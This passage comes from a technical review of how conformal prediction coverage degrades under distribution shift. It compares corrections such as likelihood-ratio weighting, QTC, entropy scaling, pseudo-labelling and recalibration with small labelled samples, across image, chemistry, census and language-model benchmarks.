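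Lee also offers a theorem that links concentration to coverage. It in effect treats the concentration C as the share of the predicted probability that the top column controls, and assumes that after a shift this column gives the true class almost no probability. If the other columns give it an average probability of h, and there are K classes, the average APS score of the true class is at least

1 − (K − 1)(1 − C)h.

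For shipping condition, the bound is 0.52, with C = 0.507 and h set to 1/45 as if the other columns contained no information. The true class already had an average score of 0.54 during the calibration period, so the bound does not imply that its score gets worse. The same is true of the other four tasks to which Lee applies the formula. In addition, SHAP values measure influence on a prediction, which need not match a share of its probability.

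The type of output can affect coverage more than any of this. In the first version, coverage on a clinical-trials task about adverse events fell from 88.6% to 25.5% when the output was a class, but only from 91.9% to 88.5% when it was an interval from conformalized quantile regression.

For now, concentration is easy to check and is a reason to look more closely at a boosted-tree model, especially if the top column is an identifier. Dropping that column and retraining would test the explanation directly, but Lee leaves such experiments to future work.

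### Retraining and adaptive thresholds

Retraining recovered only part of the lost coverage. In the first version, Lee tracked shipping condition from February to December 2020.

| Retraining | Mean coverage | Lowest month |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 22.2% | 10.8% |
| Every six months | 27.0% | 11.4% |
| Every three months | 41.1% | 20.7% |
| Every month | 32.0% | 0.6% |

Lee recommends retraining every three months and says this achieves 85% of the possible improvement. The correct share is 28%, because coverage rose by 18.9 points and needed to rise by 67.8 to reach 90%. The 85% appears to be the gain divided by the starting coverage of 22.2%. The difference between quarterly and monthly retraining could be due to chance (p = 0.24). For sales office, coverage was already 99.8% or higher, and retraining made no difference.

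The two versions give different results for adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which adjusts the threshold as labels arrive. In the first, ACI covered 0.0% of cases at all three step sizes, against 0.2% for a fixed threshold, and Lee concluded that ACI does not help. The revision reports that ACI regained coverage, but with sets too large to be informative. The later result is more plausible, because a rule that keeps widening the sets after misses should eventually include the true label, unless the implementation limits how wide they can get.

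On sales group, RAPS reduced the drop in coverage from 73.5 to 10.4 points, but its sets were again large, averaging 232 of the 459 labels. RAPS did not help on shipping condition, where the drop was 67.8 points, compared with 60.4 for APS.

### Census and community records

Coverage measurements on US census data are scarce, and they disagree on whether coverage ends up above or below the nominal level. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) calibrated income intervals in California and tested them in Pennsylvania. At a nominal 90%, split conformal prediction covered significantly more than 90%, so its intervals were wider than necessary. The experiment used conformalized quantile regression on tens of thousands of records, and coverage varied little over 50 trials.

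*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) took a model built on New York data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and applied it to South Dakota. Coverage fell below the nominal 80%. Likelihood-ratio weights improved coverage but did not bring it up to 80%. They correct only for the different mix of people, and the relation between their characteristics and income also differs between the two states.

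The same study found a coverage shortfall between two surveys on sharing COVID-19 headlines, an original with 856 participants and a replication with 1,583. Weighting again helped only slightly. Replications are a useful source of natural shifts because the second team tries to keep the questions and procedure the same.

The revised version of the COVID-19 supply-chain study includes a result for Adult Income, an older census dataset. Lee trained on people under 50 and tested on people aged 50 or over, and coverage fell by only 1.4 points. This is a split by age within one dataset, so it gives little indication of how coverage would change in another state or year.

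Two studies predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 127 social and economic measurements. Both used another designed split, choosing the test communities by racial make-up. In *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization*, split conformal prediction under-covered in two of the four shifts and over-covered in the other two. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* found slight overcoverage for the shift based on the White population and severe undercoverage for the shift based on the Black population.

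*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) would support a more systematic test. Its income task, for example, is to predict whether a worker earns more than $56,000, with New England held out. Nobody seems to have published conformal coverage on the benchmark. None of the census or community studies includes lending, where a default may occur years after the prediction and a loss of coverage could stay hidden until then.

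### Molecules from later years and other laboratories

Chemistry has better evidence, some of it from natural shifts. In *Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance*, Morger, Garcia de Lomana and colleagues (2022) built predictors for twelve biological targets linked to toxicity. They sorted the compounds by publication year, trained and calibrated on the oldest, and tested on compounds published at least five to ten years later. They used separate thresholds for the active and inactive classes.

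At a nominal 80%, coverage averaged over the two classes was 81% in cross-validation on the old compounds and 56% on the new ones. Coverage of the new active compounds was lower still, at 50%. Set size was again a poor indicator of the drop, since 83% of the sets still contained exactly one label, down from 93%.

Coverage was even lower when the predictors moved from public data to a company's own compounds, at 47% for liver toxicity and 50% for a test of genetic damage. In the genetic damage test, the predictor covered 99% of the inactive compounds and none of the 50 active ones, so the 50% average describes neither class. Morger and colleagues point out that the public and company data on liver toxicity came from different assays and species. Some of the misses may therefore reflect a different definition of toxicity. The liver test also had only 50 compounds, 15 of them toxic.

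Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, isolated the effect of new chemical families on predicting lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. They put the common scaffolds (the cores of rings and links that remain after removing molecules' side chains) in the training pool, so that every test molecule had a scaffold found nowhere else in the data.

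Nominal 90% intervals covered 84.1% of the test molecules when the calibration molecules came from the training scaffolds. Calibrating the same model on molecules with new scaffolds raised coverage of the same test molecules to 90.4% and made the intervals about 15% wider. Only the calibration data differed, so the shortfall came from calibrating on familiar scaffolds.

Interval width was weakly related to how unfamiliar a molecule was. Its rank correlation with distance from the training data was 0.18, and only 0.07 after controlling for variation in the measured values of similar training molecules. A chemist who set aside the molecules with the widest intervals would therefore not remove most of the unfamiliar ones.

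On a second task, predicting whether a molecule crosses from the blood into the brain, coverage stayed above 90% with either calibration set. Part of the excess over 90% came from a rule that adds the most likely class to any empty prediction set. Without the rule, calibration on the training scaffolds still gave 94.5% coverage.

*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports much lower coverage for the less common class in the same data. Over ten random scaffold splits, a single threshold covered 61.3% of that class on average, ranging from 38% to 80%. Coverage of the class was only 64.8% even with random splits, so most of the shortfall existed without new scaffolds. Using separate thresholds for the two classes raised its coverage on the scaffold splits to 94.1%.

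The available shift for solubility is synthetic. In *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift*, Lee, Jadamba and colleagues (2026; a different group from the supply-chain study) drew test molecules from a collection of 9,982, favoring poorly soluble ones. Each one-unit decrease in log solubility made a molecule about 1.6 times as likely to enter the test set. Over 1,000 repetitions, average coverage fell well below the nominal 90%.

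Reweighting the calibration molecules to match the estimated new mix gave coverage between 78% and 90%, depending on the estimation method and how finely it divided the solubility scale. The best result required intervals averaging 5.2 log units, against 3.2 for the worst. The resampling guarantees that the label-shift assumption holds, which favours a correction designed for label shift. A new series of drug candidates could also change how structure relates to solubility, which this experiment does not test.

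## Correcting the threshold with unlabelled data

A hospital that buys a new scanner has plenty of new images long before it has confirmed diagnoses. Several methods use such unlabelled data to set a new threshold, but none can guarantee coverage from that data alone.

Suppose two clinics' images of skin lesions have the same distribution, but one clinic uses a stricter definition of cancer. The threshold that gives 90% coverage might be 0.70 at one clinic and 0.95 at the other. A method that uses only the images returns the same threshold for both clinics, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

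A guarantee that held for every possible labelling would make the prediction sets useless. Any label left out of a set could be the correct one, so the predictor would have to return every label for at least 90% of images. Yilmaz and Heckel therefore describe the problem as impossible in general. In place of the missing labels, every correction in this section uses an assumption about the shift that the unlabelled data cannot fully confirm.

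### Weighting the calibration cases

Likelihood-ratio weighting, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed for conformal prediction in 2019, assumes covariate shift, in which each input keeps the same chance of each answer. Every input x gets a weight w(x), which is its probability density on the target divided by its density on the source. The threshold for a new input x is the smallest t for which

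(sum of w(xᵢ) over calibration cases with score sᵢ ≤ t) / (sum of all w(xᵢ) + w(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

If all the weights are equal, this reduces to the usual rank formula. If the assumption holds and the weights are exact, coverage is at least 1 − α on the target.

Suppose four of the 19 hospital patients in the first worked example are over 80, with errors of 2.1, 2.8, 4.0 and 6.5 days. People over 80 make up 20% of patients at the first hospital and 40% at the second, so their weight is 2 and everyone else's is 0.75. The 19 weights add up to 19.25, and a new patient over 80 adds 2, for a total of 21.25. Errors up to 4.0 days account for 17.25 of that total, or 81%, which is not enough. Including the error of 6.5 days brings the share to 90.6%, so the threshold for this patient rises from 4.0 to 6.5 days.

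If half of the second hospital's patients were over 80, their weight would be 2.5. For a new patient over 80, the 19 errors would then make up only 88.6% of the total weight. No finite threshold would be high enough, so the interval would include every possible length of stay.

Ying, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Prediction*, examined how often this happens in a simulated regression task. Calibration and test inputs followed bell curves of equal width, which they moved apart in steps. With exact weights, coverage stayed above the nominal 90%, but more of the intervals became infinite as the curves moved apart. Coverage among the finite intervals fell below 90%, especially with small calibration samples.

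An infinite interval always contains the true value, so only finite intervals can miss. Ying and colleagues prove that coverage among finite intervals is at least 1 − α/f, where f is the share of intervals that are finite. At a nominal 90%, this bound is 86% if 30% of intervals are infinite and 80% if half are. A test of a weighted method should therefore report the share of infinite intervals, or of sets containing every label, and the coverage of the rest.

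Data from several hospitals can reduce the problem. One remedy that Ying and colleagues propose builds a separate interval from each of a few selected hospitals, at a higher nominal coverage, and keeps only the values that all the intervals share. With two hospitals, each interval would use 95% to give 90% overall. If one hospital's interval is infinite, the combined interval is still finite as long as the other hospital's is. They tested this only in simulations.

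The weights also have to be estimated, usually with a classifier that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of coming from the target, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The estimates become unstable when source and target are easy to tell apart, because raising the chance from 99% to 99.9% raises the weight from 99 to 999.

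### The DomainNet comparison

DomainNet is a collection of images in six styles: photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, quick drawings and infographics. Yilmaz and Heckel used it to compare weighting with their own method, Quantile Thresholded Confidence (QTC). They chose infographics as the target because coverage barely fell on the other styles.

When the calibration data included all six styles, weighting closed the coverage gap and QTC closed much of it. QTC did slightly better than weighting when the calibration data contained only photographs. The two methods returned sets of similar size in both tests.

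Weighting's success in the six-style test is weak evidence that it works without target labels, because the calibration data included labelled infographics. Giving those images large weights is close to recalibrating on the target. The photograph-only test is closer to what a user without target labels faces. Even in that test, the network had an advantage that many deployed models lack, because its training had already used target images to make its features similar across styles.

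Yilmaz and Heckel also tested a stricter weighted method, which aims to reach the nominal coverage with nearly every calibration set rather than on average. At nominal rates above 90%, its prediction sets tended to include almost all the labels in both tests.

Weighting has a mixed record elsewhere, as the iWildCam and pancreatic cancer results showed.

### Matching the model's confidence

QTC assumes that misses become more common as low-confidence predictions do. It sets a stricter nominal rate, 1 − β, so that calibrating on the source at that rate gives the intended coverage of 1 − α on the target. For each unlabelled image, it uses only the probability the model gives to its first choice.

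QTC estimates β in two ways. The target-based estimate starts from the least confident target images:

1. Find the value below which a share α of the target images' top probabilities fall. For 90% coverage, suppose 10% of target images have a top probability below 0.30.
2. Set β to the share of source images below the same value. If this is 3%, β is 0.03.

The source-based estimate starts from the most confident source images:

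1. Find the value that only a share α of the source images' top probabilities reach. Suppose 10% of source images have a top probability of at least 0.98.
2. Set β to the share of target images that reach the same value. If this is 4%, β is 0.04.

QTC takes the smaller of the two, 0.03, and calibrates on the labelled source images at 97%, which raises the threshold and enlarges the prediction sets. This last step works with any score.

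Yilmaz and Heckel combine the estimates because each fails on some datasets. On BREEDS, the network is so confident that the target-based estimate has few low-confidence images to use, and the source-based estimate can do better. On DomainNet, the source-based estimate failed to improve coverage. The network was so confident there that the cut-off in step 1 was close to 1, and a cut-off that high is a poor measure of how the two sets of images differ.

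With THR at a nominal 90%, QTC closed almost all of the coverage gap on the ImageNet variants and three BREEDS datasets tested. The recovery was large on ImageNet-Sketch, where uncorrected THR had covered only 38% of examples. QTC also helped with APS and at other nominal rates. With RAPS, it reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Yilmaz and Heckel plot these results without exact figures and do not report set sizes for them, so it is hard to judge how much larger the prediction sets became.

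They also prove that the target-based estimate works in a simple model of shift. Each case has one clue that is always reliable and another that agrees with the label only some of the time, and the shift changes how often it agrees. A classifier that relies partly on the unreliable clue makes all its mistakes and all its low-confidence predictions on cases where that clue is misleading. If misleading clues become twice as common, the error rate and the share of low-confidence predictions both double, so we can use the second to predict the first.

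The proof also bounds the error for finite samples, but the bound is very loose. If the unreliable clue agrees with the label in 90% of source cases and 50% of target cases, the bound requires about 920,000 cases in each sample to ensure, with 95% confidence, that β is accurate to within 0.05. An error of 0.05 would still exceed the β of 0.03 in the example.

QTC can also make coverage worse. If the model becomes more confident on the target, both estimates exceed α and QTC lowers the threshold. Lowering it is appropriate when the target is easier but not when the model is confidently wrong, and the top probabilities look the same in both cases.

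### Scaling by entropy

Kasa and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. It is zero when one class has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten classes share it equally. On their datasets, higher average entropy went with a lower average probability for the true class. Their correction for THR has three steps:

1. Compute the entropy of the model's prediction for every unlabelled target image.
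2. Take the value that 90% of these entropies do not exceed, if nominal coverage is 90%. If this value is below 1, use 1 instead.
3. Multiply every class probability by this value, or by its square, and compare the result with the original cut-off.

Suppose the source cut-off admits every class with a probability of at least 0.20, and the value from step 2 is 2.5. Linear scaling lowers the effective cut-off to 0.08, and quadratic scaling to 0.032.

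The minimum of 1 prevents the sets from shrinking, so unlike QTC, this correction cannot reduce coverage. But it also means entropy scaling has no effect on a task with two labels, such as Camelyon17, because the entropy of two probabilities is never more than 0.69 nats (1 bit). The rule also doesn't compare the target's entropy with the source's, so a model with high entropy on ordinary data will get larger sets even if nothing has shifted.

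### Updating the network as well

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled data to change the network itself. Kasa and colleagues combined entropy scaling with ETA, an existing test-time adaptation method. After each batch of target images, ETA adjusts the weights slightly to lower the entropy of the network's predictions. It skips predictions similar to earlier ones and gives more influence to confident ones. Lower entropy also means less scaling, so the prediction sets may be smaller.

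The table shows coverage at a nominal 90%, with average set size in brackets. All results use quadratic scaling, and the network is a ResNet-50 except for FMoW, which uses a DenseNet.

| Test images | No correction | Adaptation only | Scaling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 81% (2.5) | 81% (2.5) | 91% (7.6) | 91% (8.7) |
| ImageNet-R | 50% (3.4) | 62% (3.0) | 72% (23.3) | 80% (16.1) |
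| ImageNet-A | 3% (3.4) | 5% (3.6) | 27% (15.1) | 30% (19.1) |
| iWildCam | 84% (3.9) | 84% (3.8) | 88% (5.5) | 89% (5.6) |
| RxRx1 | 84% (82) | 87% (100) | 90% (137) | 93% (177) |
| FMoW | 87% (6.2) | 87% (6.5) | 96% (15.3) | 94% (16.4) |

Scaling brought coverage to within 2 points of the target or above it on four of the six datasets. On FMoW it overshot, more than doubling the set size to correct a gap of 3 points. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where the gaps were largest, coverage remained well below 90%.

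Linear scaling gave smaller sets and usually lower coverage. It reached 86% coverage on ImageNet-V2 with 4.2 labels per set, and 93% on FMoW with 10.3. So linear scaling was the better choice for FMoW and quadratic scaling for ImageNet-V2, but a user without the true labels would not know this. Kasa and colleagues used the true labels to find the ideal power, which was between 1 and 2 for mild and moderate shifts and higher for difficult ones such as ImageNet-R.

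They also tested a simple rule that ignores calibration and adds classes until their probabilities sum to 90%. On ImageNet-R, it reached 69% coverage with an average of 20.9 labels per set, almost as good as quadratic scaling. But on ImageNet-V2 it needed an average of 11.7 labels to reach 88%, and on RxRx1 it reached only 48%.

A better network helped more than adaptation did. With ViT-B, quadratic scaling alone covered 90% of ImageNet-V2 with sets averaging 2.4 labels, 78% of ImageNet-R with 8.3 and 76% of ImageNet-A with 6.5. Adding adaptation changed each coverage by at most one point. Kasa and Taylor's uncorrected APS sets for the same network were about 2.5 to 4 times as large. Their coverage was 2 points lower on ImageNet-V2 and 4 to 6 points higher on the other two datasets. Correcting THR may therefore raise coverage with a smaller increase in set size than switching to APS.

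Adaptation contributed much more on ImageNet-C. The next table gives ResNet-50's coverage at the highest severity.

| Corruption | No correction | Adaptation only | Scaling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 9% | 63% | 60% | 87% |
| Noise | 7% | 54% | 38% | 84% |
| Motion blur | 27% | 68% | 68% | 89% |

A likely reason is that a corruption changes every image in a similar way, so small updates to the network can partly undo it. The photographs in ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A have no single distortion to undo. Testing only on corrupted images would therefore overstate how much adaptation helps on newly collected photographs.

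Adaptation can also reduce coverage. Kasa and colleagues repeated the experiment with Tent, a simpler way of lowering entropy. On iWildCam, scaling alone gave 89% coverage with an average of 5.7 labels per set, while scaling with Tent gave 85% with 3.4. Tent's updates probably increased the network's confidence more than its accuracy, so the scaling became too weak.

The ImageNet-A results are less reliable than the others because they differ between tables. The average set size for scaling with adaptation is 10.1 labels in one table and 19.1 in another. For scaling alone, coverage is 27% with 15 labels in one table and 58% with 204 in another, although both results are for the same method on a ResNet-50.

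### Weighting exam questions by meaning

For language models, it is hard to estimate a likelihood ratio directly from the text of a question. Lin and colleagues first turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Their method then works as follows:

1. Compute an embedding of 384 numbers for every labelled source question and every unlabelled target question.
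2. Train a classifier to tell source embeddings from target embeddings, and convert its probabilities into weights for the source questions.
3. In the weighted threshold formula, replace the new question's weight with a regulariser, λ, equal to the largest weight of any calibration question.
4. Use the resulting threshold for the whole batch of target questions.

In the ordinary formula, a question unlike anything in the source can have such a large weight that its set has to include every option, which is the infinite-interval problem. The regulariser replaces this weight with λ, which makes such sets less common, though they can still occur.

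How common they are depends on the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Suppose 5 of 100 calibration questions have a weight of 10 and the other 95 have a weight of 0.1. The effective sample size is then about 7, and λ makes up 14% of the total weight. At a nominal 90%, no finite threshold is high enough, so every target question gets all the options. Lin and colleagues prove a bound which implies that this always happens when the effective sample size is below 9 and never when it is 81 or more.

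On the 272 MMLU subject pairs, the method reduced the number of pairs with very low coverage and raised every model's median coverage. The paper reports that the sets grew only modestly, but it plots coverage and set size without giving exact figures. The results were similar with APS, with three embedding models and with three types of classifier. Lower values of λ led to undercoverage on some pairs, and higher values quickly enlarged the sets.

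Coverage rose most for the pairs where it had been lowest and hardly changed where it had already been adequate. This is evidence that the method responds to the shift, but not as strong as Lin and colleagues suggest, because simply enlarging all the sets can produce a similar pattern. In the earlier example with exponential errors, raising the nominal rate from 90% to 95% adds 5 points of coverage on the source, but 9 points on a target where the errors have doubled. Comparing the method's sets with standard sets of the same average size would separate the two explanations.

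The method also needs enough target questions to train the classifier, so it does not suit a user who asks one question at a time. An embedding represents a question's topic, which may be a poor predictor of whether the model can answer the question. For example, two questions about the same theorem can have similar embeddings but differ greatly in difficulty.

### New mixtures of known groups

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* makes a narrower assumption, that the target contains the same groups as the calibration data in different proportions. It trains a classifier to recognise the groups. For each new image, the classifier estimates the probability λₖ that the image belongs to group k, and the threshold is the smallest q for which

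sum over groups of λₖ × mₖ(q)/(nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Here nₖ is the number of calibration cases in group k, and mₖ(q) is the number of them with scores no larger than q. If an image has an 80% chance of belonging to one group and a 20% chance of belonging to another, coverage of the first group counts four times as much.

A second version averages the estimated probabilities over all the target images and sets one threshold for the batch. This requires less of the classifier, because only the average proportions have to be right. If the classifier often confuses the groups, however, its averages will probably stay too close to the proportions in its training data, and the correction will be too small.

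The tests used ordinary ImageNet photographs in 26 groups of three classes each. They simulated 100 targets, most of them dominated by a few groups. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of coverage across these targets, in percentage points, at a nominal 90%.

| Network and score | Uncorrected | Threshold per image | Threshold per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, THR | 90.5 ± 2.6 | 91.0 ± 0.9 | 91.2 ± 0.6 |
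| Vision transformer, RAPS | 90.3 ± 1.6 | 90.9 ± 0.8 | 91.1 ± 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, THR | 90.7 ± 2.7 | 90.9 ± 0.9 | 91.2 ± 0.8 |
| CLIP, THR | 90.9 ± 2.3 | 91.0 ± 0.7 | 91.2 ± 0.7 |

The means were already close to 90% without correction because some simulated targets were harder than the calibration data and others were easier. The correction helps by reducing the spread between targets. Roughly one target in six would have coverage below 88% with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, but almost none would with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

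The corrected means are slightly too high because the formula adds 1 to the number of cases in every group, whereas the standard formula adds 1 only once. Each group had about 75 calibration images, so this raises coverage by 1.2 points when the groups are equally common. In another test, with 15 groups of 17 classes, the excess nearly disappeared.

A simpler safeguard is to use the threshold of the hardest group for everyone. This kept coverage above the nominal level on every simulated target, but far above it on most.

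The paper also has a version for data without group labels. For each new image, this version keeps only the most similar calibration images, such as the top 5% or 10%, and gives the closest ones more weight. It reduced the spread less than the versions with group labels. The paper optimised one of this version's parameters for each nominal rate, with values from 0.20 to 2.05, so a user who had to choose the value in advance might see a smaller benefit.

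None of these results includes set sizes. The simulation also guarantees that the method's assumption holds, but that assumption would not hold for the unfamiliar breeds in Living-17.

### Calibrating on the model's own labels

The most direct way to replace missing labels is to treat the model's top prediction for each target image as correct and calibrate on these pseudo-labels. Siahkali and colleagues show why this tends to fail. Their score for a class is the highest raw output among the other classes minus that class's own raw output, so it is negative for the top prediction and positive for every other class. Because every pseudo-label is a top prediction, all the calibration scores are negative, and so is any finite threshold. Each prediction set then contains either the top prediction or nothing, so coverage cannot exceed the model's accuracy.

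Set size is no help in detecting this problem. With a nominal 80%, the sets average about 0.8 labels however severe the shift is.

As a remedy, Siahkali and colleagues propose keeping the pseudo-label when the prediction has low entropy and replacing it with a random class when the entropy is high. Random classes usually have worse scores, which raises the threshold. They set the entropy cut-off using labelled source data, choosing the highest value at which the procedure still reaches nominal coverage on the source.

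They tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs with 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), after changing the images' appearance and adding noise. The table shows coverage at a nominal 80%, with average set size in brackets. The last column shows the ideal case, which uses the true target labels.

| Images and noise | No correction | Pseudo-labels | Partly random labels | Entropy scaling | True labels |
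|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mild | 72% (0.7) | 78% (0.8) | 90% (1.0) | 99% (2.0) | 80% (0.8) |
| MNIST, strong | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 62% (3.1) | 80% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, mild | 76% (0.9) | 70% (0.8) | 90% (1.5) | 77% (1.0) | 80% (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10, strong | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 39% (1.2) | 80% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, mild | 75% (4.5) | 42% (0.8) | 93% (15.2) | 95% (17.3) | 80% (5.8) |
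| CIFAR-100, strong | 56% (5.0) | 26% (0.8) | 86% (24.6) | 84% (20.5) | 80% (17.1) |

Plain pseudo-labels reduced coverage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Partly random labels did much better, but their coverage ranged from 53% to 93%, so they do not reliably give the chosen rate. Their prediction sets were more than twice as large as needed under mild noise on CIFAR-100, and missed nearly half of the digits under strong noise on MNIST.

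Entropy scaling, which had worked fairly well on ImageNet-V2, covered only 39% of CIFAR-10 images under strong noise. Its sets averaged 1.2 labels when 5.1 were needed, which suggests that the network stayed confident as its accuracy fell. A fifth method, which also uses a second network's reconstruction error on each image, achieved between 85% and 100% coverage in every test. But on MNIST its sets contained more than eight of the ten digits on average.

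Siahkali and colleagues also prove lower bounds on coverage, assuming that each class stays as frequent as before and that its images change by a limited amount. For plain pseudo-labels, the bound is the nominal rate minus at least the model's error rate on the target. If the model misclassifies 30% of target images, the guaranteed coverage at a nominal 80% is at most 50%. Thresholds set with partly random labels never have lower expected coverage than those set with plain pseudo-labels, but the condition under which they reach the nominal rate depends on the target labels, so a user cannot check it.

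### Choosing between the methods

QTC, entropy scaling and partly random labels all infer the shift from the model's uncertainty, so all three can fail when the model is confidently wrong. In the three worst cases of the supply-chain study, entropy scaling would probably have added few labels, and QTC might have removed some.

Weighting does not depend on confidence, but it needs source cases that resemble the target, and the relation between inputs and answers must stay the same. It is the more natural choice when the mix of patients or questions has changed. When the images look different, as with a new scanner or drawing style, the evidence is better for the uncertainty-based methods. The table gives coverage at a nominal level of 90% unless stated otherwise. All the methods also need labelled source data.

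| Method | Assumption | Other data needed | Coverage after correction | Set size | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio weights | Each input has the same chance of each answer as before | Target inputs | Gap closed on DomainNet with all six styles, but slightly behind QTC with photographs only | Similar to QTC | Too little overlap, giving infinite intervals and undercoverage in the rest |
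| QTC | Misses rise in step with low confidence | Target inputs | Most of the gap closed on ImageNet variants and BREEDS with THR | Not reported for these datasets | Confident mistakes |
| Entropy scaling (quadratic, ResNet-50) | Higher entropy means a lower true-class probability | Target inputs | 91% on ImageNet-V2, 72% on ImageNet-R | 7.6 and 23.3 labels | Confident mistakes, and no effect with two labels |
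| Entropy scaling with adaptation | Lowering entropy also improves the predictions | Target inputs and access to the network's weights | 91% on ImageNet-V2, 80% on ImageNet-R | 8.7 and 16.1 labels | Updates that raise confidence more than accuracy |
| Embedding weights for language models | Questions with similar embeddings have similar scores | A batch of target questions | Higher median on MMLU for all 16 models | Modest increase | A few calibration questions carry most of the weight |
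| Subpopulation-adaptive thresholds | The target is a new mixture of known groups | Target inputs, and group labels for the source | About 91%, with little spread between mixtures | Not reported | A group missing from the calibration data |
| Partly random pseudo-labels | Class frequencies stay the same and images change by a limited amount | Target inputs | 53% to 93% at a nominal 80% | 1.0 to 24.6 labels | Oversized sets under mild shifts, misses under strong ones |

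## Recalibrating with a small labelled sample from the new setting

A random sample of labelled cases from the new setting restores the coverage guarantee, which unlabelled data cannot do. The user keeps the same model and score, and applies the usual rank formula to the sampled cases. Because these cases are exchangeable with the next case from the new setting, the guarantee holds even if the model performs badly there.

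Recalibration moves one cut-off and leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so it does not make such a model more accurate. If the true answer often ranks low, the prediction sets have to include many wrong answers to reach the target coverage, as in the 339-label sets that Correia and Louizos needed on the most heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs. The restored coverage is also only marginal, an average over all cases, so it may still be poor for some classes or patient groups.

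### How many labels are enough

A finite threshold takes at least 9 labels for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

With nine labels, the threshold is the largest of nine scores, so a single odd case can determine it. If the cases are independent and no scores tie, the coverage of a threshold from one such sample follows a known law:

1. Convert each score into the share of target cases that score no higher. Whatever the model, these shares have a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
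2. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Its coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers.
3. This quantity has a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. Its mean is k/(n+1) and its variance is k(n+1−k)/((n+1)²(n+2)).

The table applies this law to a nominal 90%.

| Labels | Rank used | Mean coverage | Standard deviation (points) | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
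|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 | 23% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 4.1 | 11% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 | 5.5% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 2.1 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 451 | 90.0% | 1.3 | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 | under 0.1% |

Rounding matters in the smallest samples. With 18 labels, the threshold is the largest score and mean coverage is 94.7%. With 19, it is the second largest and mean coverage is 90%, so one more label can make the sets noticeably smaller.

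Some users will want to be 95% confident that their own threshold covers at least 90% of cases. They need at least 29 labels. With 100 labels, they would use the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, which raises mean coverage to 95%.

All these counts are for independent cases, so the row for 50 labels is a better guide than the row for 500 in the earlier example of 500 patches from ten patients.

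If the shift is mild, recalibrating on a small new sample can leave coverage further from the target than keeping the old threshold would. In the earlier regression model with exponential errors, suppose the errors grow by 10% at the new site. The old threshold then covers 87.7% of cases, 2.3 points below the 90% target. A threshold set from 50 new labels would typically miss the target by more, and it takes about 170 labels to bring the standard deviation of its coverage down to 2.3 points. The user does not know the size of the shift in advance, but can use the new labels to measure the old threshold's coverage before replacing it.

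### A separate threshold for every class

Setting a separate threshold for each class takes many more labels. At nine labelled images per class, iWildCam's 182 classes would need at least 1,638, and that number would be enough only if someone could pick images by class. A small random sample is likely to have fewer than nine cases from a rare class. For a class that makes up 1% of cases, it takes about 1,440 randomly sampled labels to have a 95% chance of getting at least nine.

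Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, set a stricter target of 95% confidence that all the classes reach 90% coverage at once. With 60 classes, their procedure needs 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total, to make every threshold finite. With 345 classes, it needs 91 per class, or 31,395 in total. When they simulated random labelling of that many cases, with the most common class ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59% of the thresholds were still infinite on average. They also prove that for K classes and a permitted error of ε in each threshold, the number of labels must grow in proportion to K log K/ε², so halving the permitted error quadruples the number of labels needed.

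Their experiment on NTU-60, a collection of recordings of 60 human actions, compares a few target labels with many source labels. The people in the target recordings were new. Han and colleagues averaged coverage over the six worst-covered classes:

- Class thresholds from the source gave 79.3%, with 4.6 labels per set.
- Class thresholds from 19 target labels per class gave 75.7%, with 7.0 labels per set.
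- Target labels overtook the source at about 42 per class, or 2,520 in total.
- The full pool of target labels gave 83.6%. Picking the six lowest of 60 measured coverages biases the result downward, so it would probably fall short of 90% even with perfect thresholds.

With 79 labels per class, the stricter procedure also produced sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class thresholds. With 149, they were still 2.25 times as large.

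Source labels are not a safe substitute for labels from the new setting. When Han and colleagues moved from NTU-60 to a dataset recorded with different sensors, marginal coverage was about 50% and the worst class had essentially no coverage, whether or not they used class-specific thresholds. They found nothing in the source thresholds that a user could have used to predict this failure.

### Tissue slides and blood cells

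*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* tested recalibration on Camelyon17 with five networks trained on slides from three hospitals. With APS thresholds set on 1,000 patches from those hospitals, coverage matched the nominal rate on other patches from the same hospitals but fell short at two new ones. Recalibrating on 1,000 patches from the new hospitals returned coverage to the nominal rate. The results are averages over the five networks and ten calibration samples, and the paper plots them as curves without giving exact values.

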